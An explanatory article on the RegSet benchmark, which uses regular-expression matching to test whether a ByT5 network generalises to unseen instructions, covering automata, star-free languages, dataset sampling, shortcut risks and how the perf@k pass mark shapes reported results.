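# Regular-expression matching as a test of whether neural networks generalise to unseen instructions

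## Regular expressions, automata and the problem of unseen instructions

A regular expression, or regex, is a formula that describes a set of strings. A programmer can use one short regex to find every date in a long file. Theoretical computer scientists use a stricter version that has only letters and three operators, where each regex determines whether any given string matches.

A regex is a very simple kind of instruction. It specifies what to check, the string is the data, and the answer is yes or no. In *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?*, Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022) used their own dataset, RegSet, to train a neural network on one collection of regexes and test it on others it had not seen. A network that has learned how regexes work should be able to apply a new one, while a network that has learned only particular matching tasks should fail.

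### Strings, languages and the three operators

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, here a and b. A string is a finite sequence of these symbols, such as `abba`. The empty string, ε, has length zero. A language, in the technical sense, is any finite or infinite set of strings.

Regular languages are built with three operators from the empty set, the set containing only ε, the set containing only `a`, and the set containing only `b`.

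- Union, `|`, takes everything in either of two languages. `a|bb` matches the strings `a` and `bb`.
- Concatenation has no symbol of its own. It puts a string from one language in front of a string from another, so `(a|bb)b` matches `ab` and `bbb`.
- Repetition, `*`, also known as the Kleene star, joins zero or more members of a language end to end. `(a|bb)*` matches ε, `a`, `bb`, `abba` and infinitely many others, since each repetition may use a different member.

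Without parentheses, the star applies first, then concatenation, then union. The regex `a*b` therefore matches zero or more a's followed by a single b. The regex `(a*b)*` matches zero or more such blocks in a row, so it matches `aabab` but not `aba`, whose last a has no b after it.

Different regexes can define the same language, which is the set of strings they match. For example, `a*` and `aa*|(aa)*` both match exactly the strings made up only of a's, including the empty string. In the second regex, `aa*` covers every string of one or more a's, and `(aa)*` adds the empty string. Finlayson and colleagues use this pair to distinguish properties of the expression, such as whether it contains a union operator, from properties of the language, such as how many strings it contains. The pair also shows that an unseen regex is not always an unseen task, because a network trained on `a*` and then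 given `aa*|(aa)*` still has to recognise the same strings.

### A machine for `(aa)*`

The membership task is to decide whether a given string belongs to a given language. Every regular language has a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that can do this. A DFA has a fixed number of states, including one starting state and some accepting states. It reads the string from left to right, and each letter moves it from its current state to exactly one next state. The string belongs to the language if the DFA is in an accepting state after the last letter. The DFA with the fewest states for a language is called the minimal DFA, and it is unique apart from the names of its states.

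The regular expression `(aa)*` matches strings with an even number of a's and no b. Its minimal DFA has three states: Even, Odd and Dead. The machine starts in Even, the only accepting state. Each a switches it between Even and Odd. A b moves it to Dead, where it stays whatever it reads next.

On the string `aaaa` the machine passes through Even, Odd, Even, Odd and Even, and accepts. On `aaba` it passes through Even, Odd, Even, Dead and Dead, and rejects; after the b, the last a cannot change the result. Odd and Dead are both rejecting states, but they cannot be merged, because a string in Odd will be accepted if one more a follows, while a string in Dead will be rejected whatever follows. The machine does not store how many a's it has read, only whether the number is odd or even, which is all the task requires.

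### Star-free languages

Some languages have a star in their usual regex but do not need one. A regular language is star-free if it can be described using only union, concatenation and complement, where the complement of a language is the set of all strings outside it. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives `(ab)*` as an example. A string belongs to `(ab)*` exactly when it does not begin with b, does not end with a, and does not contain `aa` or `bb`. `(ab)*` is therefore the complement of the union of the four sets of strings that these conditions exclude. Describing those sets requires a way to write "any string at all", which can be done without a star as the complement of the empty set.

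`(aa)*` cannot be described this way. The strings `aaa` and `aaaa` start and end with the same symbol and contain the same neighbouring pairs, but only `aaaa` matches. Forbidding longer patterns does not help, because the same problem arises with longer strings.

The difference also shows in the automata. *Syntactic Complexity of Star-Free Languages* (2011) states that a language is star-free exactly when its minimal DFA has only trivial permutations, which means that no input string makes a group of states change places among themselves. In the machine for `(aa)*`, a single `a` swaps Even and Odd. The minimal DFA of `(ab)*` also has three states, one of them dead, and the other two also form a loop, but the two legs of the loop need different letters. An `a` takes the machine from its starting state to the halfway state, and a second `a` takes it to the dead state. No string swaps the two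 live states, so the language is star-free.

Automata for star-free languages can count up to a threshold, a result of McNaughton and Papert (1971) on which *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) draws, but they cannot count in cycles. For example, "at least three a's" is star-free, but "a number of a's divisible by three" is not. Even expressions that look nearly identical can differ in this way. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) classifies `(ab)*` as star-free but not `(abab)*`, because an automaton for `(abab)*` has to track whether the number of `ab` blocks so far is even. The distinction matters here because transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have particular trouble with cyclic counting.

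### Learning from instructions

Most supervised learning gives the network no instructions. Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning from Task Descriptions* that this is odd, because researchers already write a description of the task for the human annotators who label the examples. The researchers then discard the description and leave the network to infer the task from the labelled examples. Weller and colleagues proposed giving the network the description as part of its input.

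Finlayson and colleagues turned this into a general scheme with an instruction language R and a set of tasks T. Each task has an instruction r from R and examples that pair an input x with its correct output y. The network has to learn a function `f(r, x) = y`. It trains on some of the tasks and is tested only on others. For regexes, R is the set of all regexes, x is a string, and `f(r, x)` is 1 if x belongs to the language of r and 0 otherwise.

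A small example from their paper shows why a network needs the regex as well as the string. The training set has `a*b` and `(ab)*`, and the test set has `(a*b)*` and `a*`. The string `aab` matches `a*b` and `(a*b)*` but not the other two, so a network that ignores the regex must give the same answer all four times and gets half of them wrong. If it uses the regex, it has a chance on the new expressions because the instruction language is compositional. For example, `(a*b)*` contains only letters, concatenation and stars, which all occur in the training expressions in other arrangements.

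Older ways of training are limiting cases of the same scheme.

| Setting | Tasks in training | Instruction | Tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task learning | one | none | the same one |
| Multi-task learning | several | none, or a short label | the same ones |
| Prompting alone | none | the prompt | whatever the prompt describes |
| Instruction learning | some | a full description | others |

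Bhattamishra and colleagues worked in the single-task setting, training networks on 27 formal languages, one at a time. For most languages they used 10,000 training strings of up to 50 symbols, and they tested on longer strings. The networks received no regex as input. Multi-task learning adds tasks but still does not generalise to new ones, because a label such as "task 7" carries no information about what task 8 might be.

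*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 commands in simplified English, such as "jump around right", each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. SCAN fits the scheme in two ways. One can treat it as a single task, "turn the command into actions", with the commands as inputs, or treat every command as a separate instruction with no input. On the second reading, each instruction has exactly one correct output and so yields only one test item. A regex, by contrast, applies to any number of strings, so an experimenter can measure how well a network handles that one instruction.

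### Three things a test can ask for

A good score on unseen material can mean different things, depending on what was missing from training. The least demanding test uses new strings for a known instruction. For example, a network trained on `a*b` with some strings is tested on `a*b` with others. A harder test uses new instructions of a familiar kind, drawn from the same sampling procedure as the training instructions (the in-distribution case). The most demanding test uses instructions of an unfamiliar kind, drawn from a different procedure (the out-of-distribution case), such as cyclic counting after training on mostly star-free languages.

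The SCAN results show that recurrent networks, which transformers have since displaced, can do well on new instructions that resemble their training data and badly on less familiar ones. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random and used 80% for training, their best network got 99.8% of the new commands right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave an accuracy of about 93%. They then trained networks on all commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on those that need 24 to 48, and the best score fell to 20.8%. In another test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but included full sets of combinations for verbs such as "walk" and "run". The best network scored 1.2% on combinations like "jump twice".

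Unfamiliarity comes in degrees, however. The same test with "turn left" instead of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy, apparently because the action of turning left also occurs in many other training commands. When training included 32 different "jump" combinations, accuracy on the rest rose to 88.4%. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts a follow-up by Loula and colleagues, who criticised the original splits and tested new arrangements of familiar words. They found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Regex experiments resemble this follow-up more than the "jump" test. With two letters and three operators, there is no new word to introduce, so a regex can be unfamiliar only in its structure or its language.

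The word "unseen" is also ambiguous because two different expressions, such as `a*` and `aa*|(aa)*`, can match exactly the same strings. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, make a similar distinction for English, between models that are tested on tasks absent from training and models that are tested only on new requests, with no clear boundaries between tasks.

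### Why not test in English?

The best-known tests of instruction learning between 2020 and 2022 used English. Weller and colleagues built ZEST, a set of 1,251 questions about US presidents, dog breeds and national parks, each to be applied to about twenty passages. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained FLAN on 62 datasets in twelve clusters, and counted a dataset as unseen only if nothing from its cluster was in training. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) held out four types of task when training their model, T0. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11. Training on instructions clearly helped with new tasks, but these experiments could not show why a particular instruction failed.

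One obstacle is that tasks in English have no clear boundaries. Sanh and colleagues call the categories "fuzzy" and note that datasets of "commonsense" range from grade-school science to do-it-yourself advice. The wording, subject, required knowledge and answer format all change together from one such task to another. Wei and colleagues could not tell which training cluster contributed most to which test cluster. Pretraining makes this worse, because the web already contains, for instance, long lists of trivia questions with their answers.

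ZEST came closest to a controlled experiment. It altered task descriptions in four ways: paraphrasing them, making a small change that reverses or shifts the meaning, combining two questions, and asking for a structured answer. The language model T5 reached the 90% mark on 22% of the unaltered questions and on 5% of those with a shifted meaning. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a shifted question counted only if the model also passed the original. The labels, which came from three crowd workers per item, are also a problem. When one of the researchers answered 55 of the tasks as a human baseline, their answers reached the mark on only 42% of them, compared with 12% for T5 on the whole test set. A model's failure may therefore be due to the question or the label.

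Success is also ambiguous evidence that a model has understood its instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave models irrelevant or misleading instructions for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the models often learned just as fast as with proper ones. Kung and Peng found that random guessing among the permitted answers scored 42.6%, against 43% for an instruction-trained model with very little data per task. Instructions do help, since the model reached 52% with 200 examples per task, and FLAN became substantially worse when Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from its training. But it is hard to establish in English how much of that help depends on what the instructions mean.

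Regexes avoid most of these problems. A regex has an exact meaning, and a short program can compute the right answer for any string, so the labels contain no noise and a perfect score is possible. The program can also supply hundreds of test strings for a single regex. Most importantly, researchers can measure difficulty by whether the language is star-free, how many strings it contains, how many operators the expression has, and how many states of the minimal DFA a particular string visits. Finlayson and colleagues could also check for prior knowledge. Before training on regexes, their network, a version of T5 that reads text character by character, did no better than chance, and neither did GPT-3 with examples in its prompt.

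The drawback of using regexes is that they differ from ordinary instructions, since a regex has no vague words or unstated assumptions. Finlayson and colleagues therefore present their findings as hypotheses for later work on natural language, where they did not test them.

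## How RegSet samples its expressions, strings and splits

A program can generate as many regexes and labelled strings as an experimenter wants, so the results depend heavily on which ones go into the dataset. RegSet has two datasets, the first of which, the Exploration set, is a broad sample of short regexes. The second, the Hard set, contains only regexes and strings with three properties that Finlayson and colleagues had found difficult for their network.

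### One regex for each language

A random sample of regexes would repeat a few simple languages many times. For example, `a*`, `a*a*`, `a*|a` and `(a|a)*` all describe the same language, which could then appear in both the training and test sets.

Finlayson and colleagues avoid this by listing regexes in order of size, from those with no operators, such as `a` and `b`, to those with six. Each concatenation counts as one operator, so `(a|bba)*` has four: a star, a union and two concatenations. For every regex, the program builds the minimal DFA of its language. Each language has only one minimal DFA, so the program can check whether the language is new, and it discards the regex if it isn't.

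Regexes with one operator add nine languages: `aa`, `ab`, `ba`, `bb`, `a|b`, `a|ε`, `b|ε`, `a*` and `b*`. The program discards `a|a` because it describes the same language as `a`. Later it discards `aa*|(aa)*`, which has five operators, because `a*` describes the same language with one. Every regex on the finished list uses the fewest operators possible for its language. Where several regexes tie, Finlayson and colleagues pick one at random.

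The number of languages grows quickly with the size of the expression. *Enumerating regular expressions and their languages* (2012) counts languages by the number of letters and operators in their shortest expression, and also removes duplicates by comparing minimal DFAs. With a two-letter alphabet, the shortest expression has five symbols for 32 languages and ten symbols for 3,978. A simple random draw from RegSet's list would therefore consist mostly of regexes with six operators. To prevent this, Finlayson and colleagues draw the same number of regexes for each operator count, or as many as they can where there are too few. In the first version of their paper, the training set has 55 regexes with fewer than four operators, and 315 each with four, five and six.

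The printed algorithm wrongly sets the quota for each operator count by dividing by six minus that count, which means dividing by zero at six operators. Dividing the remaining places equally among the remaining operator counts gives the reported numbers, since (1,000 − 55) / 3 = 315.

The scarcity of short expressions, which Finlayson and colleagues give as the reason for the low figure of 55, cannot fully explain it. By the counts in *Enumerating regular expressions and their languages*, 58 languages need at most five symbols, and therefore at most three useful operators. The 16 strings of four letters, such as `abba`, also need three operators. At least 74 languages can therefore be expressed with fewer than four operators, and some of them presumably went into the validation and test sets.

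### Strings and labels

For each regex, RegSet then samples strings of up to 15 letters, spreading the lengths as evenly as it can. The lengths can't be perfectly even because there is only one string of length zero and only two of length one. If RegSet sampled uniformly from all such strings, long ones would dominate, since about half have exactly 15 letters.

The Exploration training set has 1,000 regexes with 20 strings each. Finlayson and colleagues had fixed the total at 20,000 training examples and chose this division because it gave the best model. They aimed for ten matching and ten non-matching strings per regex. Many languages have fewer than ten matching strings within the length limit, so for these they used all the matching strings and added non-matching ones to reach 20. For example, `a|ba` matches only `a` and `ba`, so it gets two matching strings and 18 non-matching ones.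 For the empty language and the language of all strings, every string has the same label.

This imbalance affects at least half of the training regexes, because the median language size (the number of matching strings up to the length limit) is 8. Each of these regexes has at most eight matching strings and at least twelve non-matching ones, so a network that always answered "no" would be right at least 60% of the time on them.

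The validation set, used to choose the best model during training, has another 200 regexes. According to the first version of the paper, each comes with one matching and one non-matching string.

The Exploration test set has 500 regexes whose languages do not occur in training. Finlayson and colleagues balance its labels by varying the number of strings per regex, so a model gains nothing by always answering "no". For each regex, they sample as many strings as there are matching or non-matching strings, whichever is fewer, up to 1,000. The description does not specify whether this number applies to each label or to both together, so `a|ba`, which matches two strings, gets either four test strings or two.

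The test set averages about 200 strings per regex, but they are distributed very unevenly. If the test languages resemble the training languages, about half have at most eight matching strings, and a minority of large languages supplies most of the test strings. A network's accuracy is measured on only a handful of answers for a small language such as `a|ba`, compared with hundreds for a large one.

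The two versions of the paper also define language size differently. The first counts strings of up to 14 letters and gives a maximum of 2<sup>14</sup>, while the published version counts strings of up to 15 letters and gives a maximum of 2<sup>15</sup>. Both maximums are too low for their definitions. For example, there are 2<sup>16</sup> − 1 strings of at most 15 letters. The medians are the same in both versions. The error matters little for comparisons between small and large languages, but anyone rebuilding the dataset would have to check the code.

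### Shortcuts in small languages

A network can find easier ways to answer even when the labels are balanced. For example, `a|ba` matches only strings of one or two letters, but the permitted lengths run from 0 to 15, so 13 of the 16 lengths are too long for any match. If the non-matching strings are spread evenly over the lengths, a network can reject roughly four fifths of them by length alone.

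A network could score well without working out the longest possible match. A regex with no star cannot match a string that has more letters than the regex itself, so a crude rule is to count the letters in the regex, three in this case, and answer "yes" to every string no longer than that. The rule accepts both `a` and `ba`, and it correctly rejects the non-matching strings with 4 to 15 letters, which make up about three quarters of all non-matching strings. Its expected accuracy on a balanced test is close to 88%, although it ignores the union and does not distinguish `a` from `b`.

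Regexes with a star allow other shortcuts. `(ab)*` can match strings up to the test's maximum length, but a random string of four or more letters has only a one in sixteen chance of starting with `abab`. A network could therefore reject nearly all the long non-matching strings by reading their first four letters, without ever carrying out the repetition that the star denotes.

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general problem. A random string of random length is usually a non-match, but for many languages it looks so unlike a match that rejecting it shows little about what the network has learned. Butoi and colleagues therefore also make non-matching strings by editing matching ones. Neither version of the RegSet paper describes this step.

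The published results do not show whether the network used such shortcuts. These calculations follow from the sampling procedure, and Finlayson and colleagues did not test a length rule as a baseline. Adding one would be easy and would show how much of the Exploration score requires reading the regex closely.

### The Hard set

Finlayson and colleagues built the Hard set after looking at their network's mistakes on the Exploration test set. They kept three conditions:

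- the language is not star-free;
- its size is greater than 64;
- the string has more than four execution states, meaning that it takes the minimal DFA through at least five different states.

The first two conditions concern the language and the third concerns a particular string, so the Hard set can include a regex with some of its strings but not others. Finlayson and colleagues left out the number of operators because it had only a small effect. Applying the filter to the Exploration test set left 785 regex-string pairs from 16 regexes, less than 1% of the roughly 100,000 pairs. They then used the same conditions to generate a new dataset with as many training, validation and test regexes as the Exploration set.

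| Training set | Exploration | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regexes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings per regex (mean) | 20 | 20 |
| Star-free languages | 86.1% | 0% |
| Language size (median) | 8 | 368 |
| Operators (mean) | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Execution states (mean) | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| String length (mean) | 7.6 | 10.5 |

Some of these differences are side effects of the filter. Operator count was not one of its conditions, but the maximum is six, so a mean of 6.0 implies that nearly every Hard regex has six operators. The strings are longer partly because a string of n letters can visit at most n + 1 states, so the filter excludes any string shorter than four letters.

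The filter also removes many easy rejections. A string that breaks the pattern at its first letter sends the DFA to the dead state, so it has only two execution states and cannot enter the Hard set. A non-matching string usually has to follow the pattern for a while to qualify. Crude shortcuts are therefore less useful, and part of the difference between the two datasets may come from the choice of strings.

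The filter excludes the two simplest examples of cyclic counting. `(aa)*` is not star-free, but it has only eight matching strings within the limit, with lengths 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 14. `(b|ab*a)*` matches every string with an even number of a's. It has 32,768 matching strings of up to 15 letters, but its minimal DFA has only two states, so no string can visit five. The Hard set tests cyclic counting only when it is combined with other complications.

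The filter can also distort the labels. One of the eight lowest-scoring regexes that Finlayson and colleagues list from the 16 is `b((b|a)a)*a`. Its minimal DFA has five states, one of which is dead. A string with more than four execution states must visit all five, as `bbaab` does, and a string that reaches the dead state can never match. Every string that passes the filter is therefore a non-match, so a network could score 100% on this regex by always answering "no".

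It is unclear how common this is in the Hard set, because Finlayson and colleagues do not report the share of matching strings. A mean of 5.4 execution states, with a minimum of five, implies that most pairs have exactly five. A matching string with five execution states needs a DFA with at least five states besides any dead one, so non-matching strings pass the filter more easily than matching ones.

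### Four pairings of training and test

Two training sets and two test sets give four possible experiments, two of which are in-distribution. In the other two, the network trains on the Exploration set and is tested on the Hard set, or the reverse.

The Hard set has its own training split, so the network was trained and tested on Hard regexes. Had it trained only on Exploration regexes, its failures on Hard ones might have been due simply to the change of material. The network still did worse on the Hard set than on the Exploration set, so unfamiliarity alone does not account for the difficulty.

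Results on the two out-of-distribution pairings are harder to interpret because the regexes and the strings change together. When a network is trained on Exploration and tested on Hard, the share of languages that need cyclic counting rises from 139 in 1,000 to all of them. The regexes and strings also get longer, the languages get much larger, and fewer strings are easy to reject. The Hard training set has no strings shorter than four letters, but the Exploration test set has many. A network trained on Hard may therefore fail on `ab` because the regex is unfamiliar or because it was never trained on two-letter strings.

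Separating these causes would take two more test sets, one pairing Hard regexes with ordinary strings and one pairing Exploration regexes with strings that have many execution states. The second would be possible only for regexes with large enough automata. Without these tests, the low out-of-distribution scores show that the network performs poorly when the regexes and strings change together, but not which change is responsible.

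There is a small chance that a network trained on the Hard set was tested on a few of its training regexes in the Exploration test. The first version of the paper and the Allen Institute for AI's code repository, *RegSet*, both describe excluding Exploration training regexes from the Hard set, but neither mentions excluding Exploration *test* regexes. Only 16 of the 500 test regexes passed the Hard filter, so any overlap could affect at most about 3% of the test, and it would probably have raised a score that was low anyway.

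The repository also contains a third dataset, "Mixed", with its own training, validation and test splits, but the paper reports no results for it. If it combines the other two, as its name suggests, it could be used to test whether one network can learn both kinds of regex when trained on both. The Allen Institute for AI archived the repository on 4 November 2025, and it has been read-only since.

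### What "unseen" guarantees

Each language appears only once in RegSet, so no regex in the Exploration test tasks can be a reworded training regex. Most instruction datasets have no such safeguard. *SLR* (2025), a benchmark of automatically generated logic problems, verifies that no rule from its training set reappears in its test set, but says that complete independence of meaning is hard to ensure.

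The guarantee covers only the training that Finlayson and colleagues did themselves. Nobody outside the developer can inspect a large language model's training data, so studies of these models need a different definition of "unseen". In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked such models to construct automata, and counted a problem as unseen if they could not find it in search results, textbooks or online repositories. They acknowledge that the problem could still be in the training data. RegSet needs this kind of search less, because its network performed at chance before it was trained on regexes.

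A test language can be new and still be very close to a training language. For example, `(ab)*` and `(ba)*` are different languages, so RegSet's procedure allows one in training and the other in test, even though swapping a and b turns each into the other. Swapping the letters in any regex leaves the number of operators, the language size and the shape of the minimal DFA unchanged. Reversing every string in a language also produces a closely related one, as with `a*b` and `ba*`.

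This is an inference from the published procedure. Finlayson and colleagues do not report how many test regexes have a mirror image in training. Such pairs should be most common among short regexes. The training set has as many regexes with four operators as with six, but there are far fewer languages to choose from with four, so the chance of including both members of a pair is much higher.

Solving `(ba)*` after training on `(ab)*` would still be a modest form of generalisation. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a model has to return whichever symbol followed a given symbol earlier in the sequence. Renaming all the symbols consistently doesn't change the rule, and the same mechanism solves both versions. A network that treats a and b as interchangeable has learned something about structure, but not necessarily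 how to interpret a new structure, which instruction learning requires.

In *ReSyn*, Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule. Their networks do the reverse task, writing a regex that fits a set of example strings. Before training, they removed every regex that had the same structure as a test regex, ignoring the specific letters. Under this rule, RegSet could not have `(ab)*` in training and `(ba)*` in the test.

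However, the rule would also exclude `(aa)*`, which has the same written structure as `(ab)*` but, unlike it, requires cyclic counting. It would miss the pair `a*b` and `ba*`, because the star is in a different place in each. For RegSet, a better check would be to swap the letters and reverse the strings of each training language, look for the resulting minimal DFAs in the test set, and score those regexes separately.

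Because RegSet keeps only one regex per language, it cannot test whether a network treats equivalent regexes alike, as someone who understands regexes would. For example, `a*` and `aa*|(aa)*` match the same strings, but the second is not in the data. RegSet also leaves out every expression with more operators than its language needs, although people often write regexes, and instructions in general, in a roundabout way. A network could therefore do well on RegSet and still give different answers to two wordings of the same task.

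*NILE* (2026) includes a task of this kind in ordinary language. A model must classify whether a student's German description of a formal language means the same as the correct description. "Words that contain three a's in a row" is equivalent to "words that contain `aaa`", but "words that contain three a's" is not.

A version for RegSet would need little new work, because the enumeration already generates many regexes for each language before discarding all but one. An experimenter could keep several for each test language, pair them with the same strings, and count how often the network's answer differs between equivalent regexes.

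## How the pass mark changes RegSet's results

Finlayson and colleagues count a regex as learned if their network labels at least 90% of its test strings correctly. By that standard, the network learns 89.6% of new Exploration regexes and 65.6% of new Hard ones, a gap of 24 points. The gap would have been 15 points with a pass mark of 80% and 55 points with one of 100%. The pass mark also affects which of the two out-of-distribution experiments has the better result.

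### The network and its training

The network is ByT5-Large, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that reads and writes text. Most language models cut text into tokens, which are often several letters long. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version of T5 that reads single bytes instead, so every `a`, `b`, `|` and `*` reaches the network as a separate symbol. An ordinary tokeniser might cut `aabba` into `aab` and `ba`, and the network would then have to learn how each piece is spelled before it could follow a pattern letter by letter.

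ByT5 had been pre-trained on text in more than 100 languages, by filling in gaps of about 20 bytes. Finlayson and colleagues chose a pre-trained network because earlier studies had found that pre-training often helps even with unrelated tasks. They gave it a regex, a space and a string, such as `(ab)* abab`, and trained it to write "True" or "False". It went through the 20,000 training examples 200 times in batches of 32, which makes 125,000 updates. They kept the version of the network with the best validation accuracy. The first version of their paper describes a validation set of only 400 strings, so a difference of one percentage point between two versions of the network could easily be chance.

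The chance-level result for GPT-3 is out of date. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a check in which various models received the regex `ab(abc)+`, where `+` means one or more repetitions, along with 100 strings, one at a time. In about half of the strings, one letter might have been changed at random. The leading commercial models did extremely well, but a score on one regex cannot show how many others a model would get right.

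### Scoring by regex

If Finlayson and colleagues had pooled all the answers, one language with 1,000 test strings would have counted as much as 250 languages with four. They therefore work out the accuracy for each regex first:

`acc(r) = correctly labelled test strings of r / all test strings of r`

They then combine these accuracies in two ways, where N is the number of regexes in the test:

`mean accuracy = (acc(r1) + acc(r2) + ... + acc(rN)) / N`

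`perf@k = (number of regexes with acc(r) ≥ k%) / N`

Both measures give every regex the same weight. Their main measure is perf@90, and they also report perf@80 and perf@100.

Networks with the same mean accuracy can have very different perf@90 scores. Suppose network A labels every string correctly for seven regexes out of ten and 60% of the strings correctly for the other three, while network B labels 88% of the strings correctly for each of the ten. Both have a mean accuracy of 88%, but A has a perf@90 of 70% and B has a perf@90 of zero. A has fully learned most of the instructions, while B makes mistakes on all of them. Finlayson and colleagues regard mean accuracy as the less desirable measure because it does not distinguish such cases, and they call accuracy "misleading" in their conference slides. With a pass mark of 80%, however, B passes on all ten regexes and A still passes on only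 seven.

ZEST, the English question dataset, already had a measure of this form. Weller and colleagues defined "competence", written C@T, as the share of tasks on which a model's score reaches T. In their worked example, which uses yes-or-no tasks scored by accuracy, C@90 and perf@90 are the same formula. Other work also used C@T before RegSet, including *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021). Finlayson and colleagues model their setup on ZEST but do not mention C@T where they define perf@k, so it is unclear whether they took the measure from there.

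A mark of 90 means different things in the two datasets. ZEST uses F1, a score that balances wrong answers against missed ones. Its human baseline had a mean score of 74 and reached 90 on only 42% of the tasks. A strict mark on ZEST therefore partly measures how often people disagree, while in RegSet every error is the network's.

### Results at four marks

The published results for the four pairings of training and test set are as follows, in per cent.

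| Training set | Test set | Mean accuracy | perf@80 | perf@90 | perf@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Exploration | 97.1 | 96.4 | 89.6 | 69.9 |
| Hard | Hard | 88.9 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 15.2 |
| Exploration | Hard | 77.2 | 52.8 | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Hard | Exploration | 66.8 | 29.3 | 11.0 | 3.8 |

The two in-distribution experiments, Exploration and Hard, differ by 8.2 points in mean accuracy. The gap in the share of regexes that pass is 14.8 points at a pass mark of 80%, 24.0 at 90% and 54.7 at 100%. It widens so much between 90% and 100% because the network labels at least 90% of the strings correctly, but not all of them, for 50.4% of Hard regexes and 19.7% of Exploration regexes. These regexes pass at 90% and fail at 100%.

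The Hard set is more difficult than the Exploration set at every pass mark, but the size of the gap depends on the mark. A reader who sees only mean accuracy would conclude that the network handles Hard regexes fairly well, and one who sees only perf@100 that it rarely masters them.

The order also changes in the out-of-distribution experiments. The network trained on Exploration and tested on Hard leads by 23.5 points at a pass mark of 80 and by 12.4 at 90, but trails by 1.8 at 100. This reversal depends on only about 10 perfect regexes against 19, and a difference that small could be due to which regexes happened to be in the two tests.

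One or two regexes seem to have been dropped from the Exploration test. With 500 regexes, each would be worth 0.2 points, so the table's 69.9% and 29.3% would be impossible, but all six Exploration percentages fit a total of 498 or 499. A likely reason is that the sampling rule produces no test strings for the empty language or the language of all strings, so a regex for either would have no score. The effect on the results is negligible.

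### How test length affects the pass rate

The accuracy measured on a regex is an estimate from a limited number of strings, and luck plays a larger part when there are few. Suppose that a network has a true accuracy of p on a regex, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of such test strings, and that its errors are independent of one another. The chance of exactly j correct answers in a test of n strings is then

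`C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)`

where `C(n, j)` is the number of ways to choose j strings out of n. Adding this up over every j that is at least 90% of n gives the chance of passing.

With 16 strings, the network needs at least 15 correct answers to pass, since 14 would be only 87.5%. If its true accuracy is 85%, which is below the pass mark, it has a 21% chance of getting exactly 15 right and a 7% chance of getting all 16 right, so it still passes 28% of the time.

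| Test strings | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing with a true accuracy of 85% | Chance of passing with a true accuracy of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 52% | 81% |
| 16 | 15 | 28% | 81% |
| 200 | 180 | about 3% | over 99% |

All three lengths are realistic for RegSet. The average Exploration regex has about 200 test strings, but a language of median size would have only eight or 16. A test of 200 strings separates 85% accuracy from 95% almost perfectly, while a test of four hardly separates them. With fewer than ten strings, a single mistake means failure, so pass marks of 90% and 100% are equivalent. Because perf@90 depends partly on the number of strings per regex, two researchers who used the same network and regexes but different numbers of strings would get different results.

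Mean accuracy does not have this problem. A short test makes the estimate for a single regex noisier, but the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and most of the noise cancels out over 500 regexes.

The effect is strongest at a pass mark of 100. A network with a true accuracy of 99% gets a perfect score on 85% of 16-string tests but on only 13% of 200-string tests. Every Hard language has more than 64 matching strings, so a typical Hard regex probably has a longer test than a typical Exploration regex. Finlayson and colleagues do not report how many test strings each Hard regex has, so we can't tell how much of the 54.7-point gap comes from test length. The 8.2-point gap in mean accuracy shows that the difference is real, but not that it is as large as the scores at 100 suggest.

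Test length may also explain the reversal between the out-of-distribution experiments. The Hard-trained network's mean accuracy on the Exploration set is 66.8%. A network with that probability of labelling each string correctly would get all four strings of a four-string test right 20% of the time. The 3.8% of Exploration regexes with perfect scores could therefore mostly be ones with very small languages. Even guessing would produce some perfect scores. The regex `ab` matches only one string, so its test has at most two strings, and a coin toss for each would get both right a quarter of the time. The paper reports a score of 0.0 for random guessing at every mark, which would be about right for long tests but is too low for a test set with many tiny languages.

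The binomial calculation probably overstates how much a long test reveals, because errors are not independent. A network that misreads one branch of a union will tend to get all the strings in that branch wrong, so 200 strings that exercise the same branch provide much less information than 200 independent trials.

### How strict should the mark be?

The argument for a strict pass mark is that the labels contain no noise. Finlayson and colleagues therefore expect a network with enough training data to interpret every regex perfectly, at least in-distribution. Anyone who knows what `(aa)*` means can apply it to any string of moderate length, so a score of 85% would suggest that they were using some other rule.

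A strict mark also excludes some shortcuts, but it is less effective when the test is short. The crude length rule for `a|ba` is right about 88% of the time, so in a long test it would usually pass at 80 and fail at 90. The actual test has at most four strings. If two match and two don't, the rule gets both matching strings right and has about a three-in-four chance on each of the others, so it passes more than half of the time at either mark.

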